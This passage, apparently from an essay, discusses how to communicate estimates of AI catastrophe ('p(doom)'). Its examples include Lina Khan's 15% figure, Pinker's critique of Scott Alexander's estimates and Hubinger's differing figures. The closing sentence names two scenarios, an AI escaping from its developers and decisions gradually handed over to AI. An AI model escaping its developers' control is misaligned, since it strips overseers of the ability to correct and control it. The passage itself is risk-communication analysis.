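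Gold is right about how listeners hear the number, but leaving it out gives them less information. Lina Khan, while chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her outlook as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as evidence that people interpret the same number very differently. It is equally good evidence that words are ambiguous, since nobody who heard only "optimistic" would have guessed 15%.

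A number is also easier to challenge than a word like "serious", because it can be compared with other probabilities. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Pinker (2026) ridicules Scott Alexander's estimates of one in five to one in three by noting that they imply that extinction is more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028.

An estimate needs a definition of the outcome and a deadline. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, reports that Hubinger had earlier put the chance of existential risk from AI at around 80%. That may be consistent with Hubinger's narrower, more recent estimate of "more than 10%", but someone who heard only one of the figures could badly misjudge how worried he is. Harford's story suggests that the speaker should also say how they expect the disaster to happen, because an AI escaping from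 its developers calls for different precautions than governments and companies gradually handing over their decisions to AI.
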